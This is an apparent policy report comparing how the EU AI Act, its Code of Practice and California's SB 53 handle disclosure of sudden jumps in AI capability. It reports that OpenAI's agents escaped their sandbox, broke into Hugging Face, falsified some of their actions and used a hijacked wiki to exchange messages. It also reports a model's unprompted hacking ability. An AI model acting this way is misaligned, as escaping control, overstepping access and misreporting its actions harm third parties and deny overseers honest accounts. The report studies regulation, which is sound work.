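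Waiting also carries an unusual risk in cryptography. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. The old encryption must therefore hold for as long as it takes to replace, plus as long as the last information sent under it must stay secret. If replacement takes one year and records must stay private for ten, a practical attack within the next eleven years would expose some of them too early.

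This explains why officials could call for immediate action while saying there was no immediate danger. The NSA's notice described a "significant threat", while a separate government statement the same day reported no "immediate and widespread threat", according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, adds that researchers expect the attacks to improve. Without that explanation, the two messages looked contradictory, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

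Announcing that a weakness exists helps attackers a little, because they learn that a search can succeed. If mathematical results cost as little as the October ones did, many groups can afford to look, and each added detail narrows the search. Attackers probably learned something from Prince's advice about RSA and elliptic curves, but it was also the most useful thing system owners heard that week. A warning is worth the help it gives attackers when a safe replacement is available, but the case for telling only the government at first is much stronger when there is none.

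Partial secrecy was failing anyway. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who said he had received a briefing on Anthropic's lattice work, posted a hash of a paper's title. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and Anthropic had used hashes in April to commit itself to unpublished bug reports. By the next morning somebody had recovered the title. A title is short enough to guess, and anyone can hash each guess until one matches. Adding a long random string before hashing prevents this, and a disclosure rule that relied on hashes would have to require it.

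If the talks with the government began by the end of the summer, at least ten weeks passed before the public heard anything official. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. He also likens the agency's reviews of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime, in which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Companies evidently report to the government, but outsiders cannot see what requires them to do so, or what requires the government to pass a warning on to the public.

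The choice of recipient also matters, because an agency that breaks codes may benefit from a weakness that other countries have not yet fixed, which gives it a reason to delay a public warning. As far as anyone can tell, the NSA did not use its position to do this in December. A duty to give the agency the details would be safer with a fixed deadline for telling the public that the weakness exists and which systems to replace.

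## The laws in force: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

It is unclear whether any law obliged Anthropic and OpenAI to tell the US government about the weaknesses they had found in cryptography. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) do oblige developers to report on advanced models. Both determine which models they cover by the amount of computing power used in training. Most of the duties then depend on a release, a schedule or an incident, and a large gain in ability is rarely enough by itself to trigger one.

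### Why legislators count operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25. California's SB 53 also uses the executive order's threshold of 10^26, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

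A developer can work out this number before training starts. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and expected to run at 40% of that speed, would together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would pass 10^25 operations after 29 days and 10^26 after 290. Recital 112 of the EU Act explains that notice is due early because companies must plan and allocate computing power in advance, so they know whether a model will exceed the threshold before they finish training it.

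*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that outsiders such as cloud companies could check a model's training compute without seeing trade secrets. Training compute also rises with cost, so the rule mostly spares small companies. Unlike a test score, it does not depend on elicitation, so a model cannot lower it by underperforming.

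SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Capability tests make it hard for developers to tell in advance because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

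However, compute is a poor predictor of particular dangers. Erben and colleagues find that it weakly predicts average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. Training after the main run can add a specific skill with fairly little compute, and better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 would also cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The text of the Act still set the threshold at 10^25 in July 2026. Leading developers presumably exceed either threshold with every major model, so the regulator learns that another large model is coming, but not what it will be able to do.

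### Level with the most advanced models

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, once a model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue in the same notice that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission also publishes a list of models in this class, so the public eventually learns which models they are.

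Erben and colleagues estimate that developers usually know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will cross the compute threshold. The notice can therefore reach the Commission months before a release, but it cannot contain test results. They suggest a second, more detailed notice after training and a third when the model is final.

Article 51 also lists benchmarks among the tools for judging high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can add specific benchmarks through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, capability evaluations and number of users. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This route could cover a small model with one dangerous skill,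 if the Commission finds out about it.

The Act does not name a benchmark, a score or a margin. In September 2026 only four points separated the best three models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the Act does not settle whether a new model two points below the third would match them. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a solution based on principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. The result would be much like Epoch's index, with similar problems with saturation and the choice of tests.

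Even with an agreed index, the definition would measure a model's position, not its progress. A company far behind the leaders could make the largest advance in its history and still not match them, while the leading company meets the definition with every new model, even one that barely improves on the last. As a trigger for disclosing capability jumps, the definition would therefore miss some large jumps and flag some small improvements.

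### Four risks that developers must assess

Developers of models in the systemic-risk class must evaluate the models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out detailed steps for meeting these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act.

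Signatories must assess four risks regardless of how a model scores on general benchmarks. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) lists them as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also look for other risks that a model might pose. These requirements are broader than some companies' voluntary policies. Anthropic's, for example, had no threshold for cyber misuse when the company assessed Mythos Preview.

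The Code sets the following order of events for a new model:

1. The developer finalises its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release.
2. It gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five working days.
3. Throughout development it runs quick tests, often automated ones, at points it has chosen in advance. These can depend on the time elapsed, the compute used or the stage of development.
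4. If the results call for it, the developer tests more deeply. It must in any case complete a full risk assessment before release.
5. It submits a Model Report before release and updates it as the risks change, according to the guide *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

A surprising result in a quick test therefore changes what the company must do next, but the company does not have to report it to the AI Office until the Model Report is due.

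Two other provisions come closer to a capability-based trigger. Developers must divide risks into severity tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with their reasons. The forecast could alert the AI Office to a particular danger long before any test detects it, which a compute notice cannot do. The forecast's usefulness depends on the tiers, however, which each developer defines for itself.

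Developers must also reassess their framework if they have reason to believe it is no longer adequate. The Code gives a model with "materially changed capabilities" as an example. The AI Office receives any updated framework within five working days of the company confirming it. A capability jump can therefore lead to disclosure, but if the company concludes that its existing framework is still adequate, it has no update to send.

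### How an ordinary score can reduce the duties

Benchmark scores matter more directly when a developer wants an exemption. According to an encyclopedia article on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must normally have independent outsiders evaluate a model, unless they show that it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. To qualify, the model must, among other things, perform comparably on benchmarks. Its developer may then also be exempt from publishing a summary of its Model Report. A jump in broad benchmark scores can therefore cause a developer to lose an exemption, even though it does not directly trigger a report.

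This is a version of the Frontier Model Forum's relative assessment, and it works best when the benchmarks are still sensitive and cover the dangerous field. Claude Mythos 5's virology score was no higher than its predecessor's, yet Anthropic had become less sure that the model was below the threshold for new biological weapons. A regulator who looked only at that score would have seen no reason for another outside evaluation.

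### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Next Web reported that companies face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and that the unit responsible had 36 people.

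The power to evaluate models is especially useful for threat-specific tests, where a company can miss a dangerous ability if it doesn't elicit the model's full capabilities. In Britain, the AI Security Institute still depends on companies' cooperation, and Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release. But a unit of 36 people could not run a biology laboratory trial for every new model. It will probably have to rely mostly on the companies' own tests and choose a few to repeat.

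Martino Lena's main criticism is that the Code specifies when developers must disclose something but largely lets them decide what is relevant. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it avoids mistaking refusal for inability. But if another developer counted refusals as failures, the AI Office would receive two scores that looked comparable even though they were calculated differently.

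She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers must make such judgements. Developers could still choose differently, but they would have to record each choice in the same place. This would help a regulator interpret threat-specific results without prescribing a single test that soon saturates.

### SB 53: the framework and the transparency report

California's SB 53 (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties discussed here fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million.

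SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. It requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks.

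Because companies must obey their own frameworks, they have an incentive to write them loosely. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, saying that a statement in its safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in its Preparedness Framework.

A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a change like Anthropic's rewording of its biological threshold also affected the framework that the company maintains for California, outsiders would see the reasons for it, though possibly only after the company had applied the new wording to a model.

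A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The system cards that companies already publish can satisfy this requirement.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This definition matters when a company gives selected partners early access. Some Project Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic published its system card on 7 April. The report was arguably due before then if the partners were mainly using the model to protect their own software, but not if they were mainly helping to evaluate it.

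### Reports about models inside the company

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. They are confidential, and the office must limit access to staff who need the information.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that if a company has to report only the assessments it makes, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, it has a reason to assess less often or less thoroughly. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring the framework to describe how the company assesses internal risks, but it does not specify which tests a company must run or how soon after building a model it must run them.

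The law's definition of catastrophic risk further narrows what these summaries must cover. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight
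- evade the control of its developer or user.

A criminal who closely directs a model during a cyberattack seems to fall outside the second category, because a human is supervising the model. Yet such attacks were a large part of the concern about Mythos Preview. The definition also doesn't clearly cover a model that finds a mathematical weakness in a widely used cipher, or one that greatly speeds up AI research, unless this leads to one of the listed events. A company may choose to assess these dangers anyway, but it could reasonably argue that SB 53 doesn't require it to report them.

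The table compares the duties under both laws. The rows for the Code apply only to companies that follow it.

| Duty | What sets it off | Who is told | Deadline | Is a capability jump enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: notice of a systemic-risk model | Capabilities level with the most advanced models, or training compute above 10^25 | The Commission | Two weeks | Only if the model catches up with the leaders |
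| EU Code: updated framework | The developer finds its framework inadequate | The AI Office | Five working days after the company confirms the update | Only if the developer decides that the framework must change |
| EU Code: Model Report | A release, or a change in the risks | The AI Office | Before release, with later updates | Not before release |
| EU: serious incident report | Serious harm | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code | No |
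| SB 53: revised framework | A material change to the text | The public | 30 days | No |
| SB 53: transparency report | Deployment | The public | By deployment | No |
| SB 53: internal-use summary | The schedule | California's emergency office | Every three months, or the company's own schedule | No |
| SB 53: critical safety incident report | One of four kinds of incident | California's emergency office | 15 days | No |

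OpenAI's August notice about Astra went beyond these duties. Until OpenAI deployed the model, SB 53 did not require it to tell the public that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. The state might have learned this earlier from a confidential summary. Anthropic's Model 2, which the company does not plan to release, would never need a transparency report.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Arnold and Llerena report that both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so an event that falls outside SB 53's definition falls outside theirs too.

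### California and the Hugging Face break-in

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the July break-in by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
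2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Nobody reported injuries or damage on the scale of a catastrophe, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents may instead have used every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide it.

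Commentators also disagree about SB 53's exception for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the law's text supports them, because the exception covers a test designed to elicit deception against the developer and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking ability.

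The hardest condition to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider the break-in, which did limited damage, too far from an event that could kill dozens of people to meet it. One could reply that hundreds of agents joining an unauthorised attack is strong evidence of the risk of a worse one. The law does not specify how much the risk must increase or how to measure it, so a developer could defend either conclusion, that the break-in met the condition or that it did not.

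The evidence also changed after officials had taken a position. The outside investigators' finding that agents had falsified some of their actions came out 16 days after the hearing. It strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI but doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena had already pointed out in July that a developer may need to investigate an incident to find out whether it is reportable, even though reporting is meant to bring such information out.

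The state would have learned little from a report anyway. SB 53 requires a report to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The report would also have been exempt from California's public records law. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a 15-day deadline counted from that day would have expired on 4 August, when the public had already known for two weeks.

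The deadline would have been more useful if the law had covered near misses, such as the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI staff saw in late May. The state would have received a report on that by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends covering near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. But the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

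### The same incident under the EU Act

GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's. It covers events that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The break-in might qualify as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental rights if the agents obtained personal data, but the public facts don't clearly establish either.

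The Act may also not have covered the main model involved. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. That could exclude the research prototype behind nearly all the agents, though not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI's notification therefore doesn't prove that it had a legal duty to report. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for companies to report doubtful cases.

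The Code's procedure would suit an incident like this one better than California's. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. OpenAI's first public account was wrong about the agents' goal, so the duty to send updates would have mattered. SB 53 allows but doesn't require developers to amend their reports.

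Outsiders still can't tell whether companies meet the EU's deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes another case, in which agents took over a dormant website in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", so the date would show whether OpenAI had complied. Publishing the dates of the incident, its discovery and the report would reveal little commercially sensitive information. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons among developers.

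### The gap at federal level

As of September 2026, the United States had no general federal requirement to disclose dangerous AI behaviour or alarming new capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes older laws that might apply. For example, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. Finding a dangerous ability in a test may trigger none of these laws. Members of Congress had introduced a bill on reporting dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, but it had not become law.

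California's choices may therefore influence other governments. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports SB 53's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. It describes the law as a critical first step that produces evidence for later policy, but concludes that California needs better evaluation, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency office, all of which have a stake in how the law develops.

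OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would address the largest gap in the law, which now covers unreleased models mainly through confidential summaries and a narrow definition of incidents. Legislators would have to choose what triggers the duty to disclose, since a model in training has no release date to serve as a deadline and may not yet have caused an incident.

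## Proposals that combine the two kinds of trigger

OpenAI has asked that California law cover models still in training. A law that did so would need a trigger other than release. Three proposals from 2024 and 2025 each offer one, relying to different degrees on threat-specific thresholds, computing power and broad benchmarks.

### Disclosing a capability but not the method

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about an earlier California AI bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, but they agreed on transparency. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed telling the public when a developer first observes a major new capability, as measured by the developer's own safety plan. The developer would disclose only that it had reached the capability, not how. The federal AI Safety Institute,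 since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could make the announcement without naming the company.

Because the duty starts with the first observation, a company could not gain time by deliberating, as it can under Anthropic's 30-day rule. The safety plan is the weak point, because Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability would not have triggered a rule based on Anthropic's voluntary policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anonymity may also not last long when so few companies lead the field. The NSA attributed December's cryptographic discoveries to unnamed AI companies, and three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had made them.

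### Calendar, compute and capability

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government runs a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders:

- at regular intervals, such as every quarter
- each time effective compute grows by a set factor
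- whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list.

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. As precedents, Hastings-Woodhouse cites company frameworks that call for new tests after a twofold (OpenAI), fourfold (Anthropic) or sixfold (Google DeepMind) increase. The size of this step determines how often reports are due. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the example from Anthropic's policy, the interval in months for a step of size k is 12 × ln k / ln 9. The interval is 3.8 months for a twofold step, 7.6 for a fourfold step and 9.8 for a sixfold step. If growth accelerated to 81-fold a year, these intervals would halve, while the interval between quarterly reports would stay the same.

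Effective compute also has no maximum, so it cannot saturate as a benchmark can. But it depends on a company's estimate of how much its methods have improved, which outsiders can't easily check.

Hastings-Woodhouse would set the threshold for reporting a capability well below the one for pausing development. A false alarm would then lead to a report rather than a pause, so the project could set a cautious threshold even if, like Anthropic in 2024, it could not predict how large the margin needed to be.

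Urgent findings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the US government's system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. All these reports would stay inside the project and the executive branch. If private companies did the work, a regulator could take the place of the project's leaders. The design does not specify when the public should be told.

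### Cheap tests first

Vanschoren's study for the EU's Joint Research Centre proposes a dual trigger for classifying models, and in the EU that classification brings reporting duties. Officials would consider both a model's general capabilities and its results on safety benchmarks, which test for harmful outputs and tendencies.

Safety benchmarks can be expensive, so Vanschoren proposes two tiers of testing. Every general-purpose model would take a set of general benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score below a minimum on the benchmarks and show no warning signs in the quick tests would generally be exempt from further testing. The others would take targeted tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as would any model intended for a high-risk use such as medical diagnosis, whatever its general score. A group of experts from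 several disciplines would set the minimum score.

Developers already do something similar, using broad gains as a reason to test for specific dangers. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model's overall capabilities had improved markedly. Scores rose on every biology and chemistry benchmark, but only the cyber results reached an alert threshold, and Google responded by planning more frequent cyber tests.

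Another developer's framework, excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses general benchmarks as "leading indicators" and limits these to benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. FrontierMath Tier 4 would have stopped qualifying by June 2026, when the best score reached 88%.

### Do broad scores predict dangerous abilities?

Staged testing works only if dangerous models do well enough on the general tests to reach the second stage. Vanschoren accepts that a model below the frontier on general tests could still help with a cyberattack, which is a problem for a scheme that exempts low scorers.

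Early evidence suggested that such models would be rare. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined 12 general benchmarks into one capability score for chat models. They compared this score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It came to 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (Ren and colleagues print these figures with a minus sign because they count ignorance of weapons as a higher safety score.)

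Models that score well on one general benchmark also tend to score well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared eight general benchmarks and found that all 28 pairs were positively correlated. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

These figures overstate how well a general score would work as a filter at the frontier. Ren and colleagues included models with half a billion parameters and others hundreds of times larger, and almost any test would rank the large ones higher. Epoch AI gives the same warning about benchmarks that cover many years of releases. A regulator has to compare leading models that are close in ability. If the relationship is linear with constant scatter, a correlation r measured across a wide range of models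 shrinks in a narrower group to

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

where k is the spread of general ability in the narrower group divided by the spread in the wider one. With r = 0.86 and a group a third as varied, r′ is only 0.49. The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide to rank correlations. WMDP also tests knowledge, which is the part of a dangerous ability most like a general exam.

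Whether a general score can reveal a dangerous skill also depends on why benchmark scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single component accounts for about half the variation in its benchmark data, and describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a dangerous skill should show up in the general score. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. A developer could then train a model heavily in virology and barely change its general score.

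The post finds weak evidence for the contingent explanation in a smaller component, which it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's models tended to be better at working as agents, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their general level would suggest. Mythos Preview's hacking ability is evidence against the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to hack.

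### Where the scores diverge

A general improvement can leave a dangerous ability unchanged. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nova Premier knew more about cybersecurity theory than Amazon's Nova Pro but was no better at practical hacking challenges. A trigger based on knowledge would have raised a false alarm about cyberattacks.

The opposite case is more dangerous for a staged rule. Anthropic's Model 2 was only slightly ahead on the company's broad index but clearly better at diagnosing research problems. AISLE's claim that small open models could recognise some of Mythos Preview's showcased flaws also suggests that a model can have a specific ability without a high general score. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's account of that work, Fort calls cyber ability "jagged", meaning that it does not rise smoothly with model size. AISLE benefits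 if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model. But if its claim about small models is even partly right, a minimum general score would exempt some models that are useful to attackers.

Abilities can also diverge within one field. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models for hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, resistance to repeated attempts to make them help, and how usable their dangerous answers were once they complied. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With 12 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant, so the study can't establish whether the measures are related.

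A trigger could use a separate index for each danger. For biology, SecureBio publishes the Bio Capabilities Index, which applies the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index to biology tests. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that some newer models score lower than older ones from the same family because they refuse more of the questions. A trigger based on this index would therefore need results from versions of the models without safeguards.

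Average scores can also hide progress. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many biology tasks are no longer informative, while recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. Take a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, where models already solve all 80 easy ones. If their success rate on the 20 hard tasks rises from 20% to 50%, the overall score rises only from 84% to 90%.

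A first stage should therefore include a few short, hard tests for each danger as well as the general benchmarks. Vanschoren's first tier does this for manipulation and loss of control, and automated biology and cyber tests would add little to the cost. The US government already reports the two kinds of result separately. CAISI measured the general ability of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and separately judged that its cyber capabilities were probably the highest of any open-weight model at the time.

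### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a company builds 20 model versions, four of which materially change the risk to the public. A broad trigger fires for all four and for eight of the other 16. A threat-specific trigger fires for three of the four and for two of the other 16.

A law could require disclosure when either trigger fires or only when both do. If the two triggers' errors are independent, the chance that both fire for a harmless version is 8/16 × 2/16, or 1/16. Among 16 harmless versions, requiring both triggers would therefore lead to one disclosure on average, and requiring either would lead to 8 + 2 − 1 = 9.

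| Rule for disclosure | Risky versions caught, out of 4 | False alarms, out of 16 | Share of notices that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad trigger alone | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Threat-specific trigger alone | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Either trigger | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Both triggers | 3 | 1 | 75% |

Here the "either" rule is worse than the broad trigger alone, because it adds a false alarm and catches no additional risky versions. The "both" rule produces the most reliable notices but misses one risky version.

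A staged rule avoids much of this trade-off by informing the regulator before the public. The company runs the cheap broad tests on all 20 versions and tells the regulator about the 12 that trigger a notice. It runs the expensive threat-specific evaluation only on those 12 and tells the public about the four that also fail it. Three of the four public notices are correct. The regulator has already been told about the risky version that the second test missed, and can ask for more testing.

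The two triggers' errors would probably not be independent, since both tests partly measure the same abilities. If both of the threat-specific trigger's false alarms were among the broad trigger's eight, the public would get two false notices instead of one, which is a small loss.

A broad trigger less sensitive than the example assumes would be a more serious problem. Suppose one of the four risky versions has improved only in virology and the broad trigger misses it. The company then never runs the expensive test on that version, and neither the regulator nor the public hears about it. A rule could also require the expensive test for a few versions chosen at random. If two were chosen from the nine that the broad trigger passed over, the chance of catching the virology version would be 2/9 × 3/4, or one in six. Over several years, these random checks would show how often the broad trigger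 misses risky versions, but they would be unlikely to catch any particular one. Requiring the test whenever a company has trained a model specially in a dangerous field would help more.

### Objections to more disclosure

In the example, two thirds of the regulator's notices are false alarms, and officials who receive many false alarms may stop reading the notices carefully. Officials may also overreact. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 after its public release, because officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted the restrictions. Early notices would give officials time to plan, but somebody still has to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next.

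*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal in which a major jump in capability requires a full report, while a quarterly report on a largely unchanged system can mostly confirm the previous one. This would save work for both the developers and the people who read their reports, and make important reports easier to spot.

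Companies also worry about trade secrets. Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal partly addresses this concern, because knowing what a model can do seldom reveals how it learned to do it. But Charnock and colleagues point out that figures on how a company allocates its computing power could reveal its strategy and push competitors to speed up their own automated research. They suggest giving regulators the sensitive material and publishing summaries, in some cases after a short delay. They also say that attackers would learn little from a general account of how a company trains its models to behave, but could exploit a description of a particular monitoring system.

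A harder problem is that a company can avoid having to report a capability by not testing for it. A staged rule helps because a high score on a cheap test obliges the company to run the expensive one, but the company could skip the cheap test for a model it doesn't release. The calendar and compute triggers in Hastings-Woodhouse's design solve this by requiring a report whether or not the company has tested anything. Each report would also have to include the results of a minimum set of tests, or the company could submit an empty one.

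Thresholds that companies choose themselves are a problem for every design that depends on them. One framework in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* justifies qualitative thresholds by their flexibility while the science is young. That is a fair reason for a company managing its own risks, but a regulator cannot easily enforce a flexible threshold. In September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse found that only xAI had named the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities in its framework, and even it had not set the scores that would trigger a response.

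An expert group like the one Vanschoren proposes could set common thresholds and revise them every six months. Even that might be too slow for tests that saturate as quickly as FrontierMath Tier 4 did. A workable compromise would let companies propose thresholds, subject to the regulator's approval, and apply changes only to models the company has not yet started testing.

### When the strongest models are never released

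In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems for internal use, possibly for as long as those systems run. A system that automates the work of scarce AI researchers could help the leading company extend its lead, and keeping it private would hide that advantage from competitors. Anthropic's Model 2 was an early example of a leading model with no planned release.

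A broad benchmark is much less appealing for internal systems, because outsiders can't repeat the test on a model they can't use. Versions are also harder to count, because companies can keep training and changing a system without a product launch to mark where a new version begins.

How a rule defines an internal model affects which models it covers. Stix and colleagues count only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Under that definition, a company might escape the duty by giving a single customer access. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the company also sells it.

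Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a company's use of such models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Under the 90-day schedule, counted from the start of internal use, the first report on Mythos Preview would have been due on 25 May, seven weeks after Anthropic publicly announced the model. Only the rule about significant changes could have produced an earlier warning, but they leave the exact definition of a significant change to future work.

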